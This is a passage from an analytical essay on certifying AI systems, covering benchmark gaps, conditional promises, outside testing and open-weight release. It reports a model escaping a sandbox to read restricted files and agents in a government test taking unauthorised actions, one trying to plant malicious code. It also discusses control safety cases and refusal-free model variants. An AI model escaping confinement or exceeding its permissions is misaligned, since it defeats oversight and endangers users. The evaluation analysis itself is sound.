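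Their proposal comes from an audit of 11 benchmarks, including one that tests the models used as judges. Two coders checked which of eight properties each benchmark scored. These properties matter when people work with a model, and include clarifying vague requests, remembering what the user has said and fitting a realistic workflow. None of the benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. A model could therefore top all of these benchmarks and still make mistakes that users have no way to catch.

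A profile for the 94.67% figure would have to show that the evidence comes from responses to fixed requests and doesn't cover checking or steering. A hospital would learn more from knowing about that gap than from a slightly higher percentage.

### When nobody checks the conditions

A sceptic could reply that conditional promises are useless in practice, because nobody can break the promise "if A, then B" when A is false. A developer could attach conditions that no hospital meets, collect its fees and truthfully say that it had broken no promise.

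Long lists of conditions make this worse. Suppose a certificate has ten conditions and 95% of hospitals meet each one. If the failures are independent, only about 60% of hospitals meet all ten. Many users may not check the conditions, as the unheeded warning in Eric Loomis's report suggests.

The objection is a good one, but it applies to promises whose conditions nobody is assigned to check. ISO 26262 assigns the checking to the carmaker. The EU's AI Act assigns it to the provider of the high-risk system, though for most of the listed uses, including insurance, the provider may carry out the assessment itself. A developer can also have software check some of the conditions. The readmission program could compare a hospital's patients with the ones in its test, and withhold scores if half the diagnoses were blank, but it couldn't detect that the home visits don't work.

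Outside testers can find problems that developers miss. During a partner's evaluation, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 exploited a weakness in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rates the case as minor but acknowledges that the partner found it and its own internal tests had not. In a separate investigation of incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found more serious instances of recklessness than its earlier system cards had reported.

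Test results also depend on the conditions testers choose. In one British government test, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it said the set-up did not reflect commercial use. The result is useful for judging what the models may do without those safeguards, but it doesn't measure how the product behaves. As the headline indicates, outside testers may also depend on the developer for access, which makes them a weak check on the developer's promises.

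### Dangers that can't wait for a use

Some dangers are serious enough that a developer has to judge them before anyone has chosen a use. Engineering has a precedent in "particular risks", which McDermid and colleagues describe as failures with such far-reaching effects that engineers analyse them separately. Their example is an aircraft engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft, and a manufacturer has to show that a new jet engine can contain a broken fan blade, whichever aircraft it ends up on. McDermid and colleagues suggest treating the dangerous capabilities on AI laboratories' lists, such as helping to make bioweapons, as particular risks.

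Laboratories rate these capabilities before release. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI's two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both had the critical rating. OpenAI still released both, and the rating triggers conditions on who may use which abilities.

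That option disappears when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. McDermid and colleagues describe three arguments that a developer might use in a safety case for a powerful model:

- **Inability:** the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** existing measures would prevent the outcome.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the outcome but can be relied on not to.

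A person who has downloaded a model's weights can leave out the filters and access rules that control depends on, and can undo the training that trustworthiness depends on. Inability is therefore the main argument left for openly released weights, and the evidence for it has to come from versions of the model that no longer refuse. Anthropic already does this for much of its testing related to biological weapons, in which it gave experts a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the training that makes the finished model decline harmful requests. This measures what the weights can do for someone who has got past the refusals.

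Mistakes also last longer with open weights. Suppose a model helps criminals do 1,000 units of harm a month, and the developer discovers this after one month. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw it, and the total harm is about 1,000 units. If people have already downloaded the weights, the harm may continue until the model is obsolete, which over five years would add up to 60,000 units.

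The objection therefore defeats any rule that developers should wait for a use before judging a model, but it doesn't show that they can assess the danger without thinking about uses. A model's bioweapons rating matters because of what some people would do with the model's help. Before publishing weights, a developer has to estimate who will download them, what those people will be able to do that they couldn't do already, and how well others can defend themselves. Although she can't name the users, her safety claim is still about what they will do.
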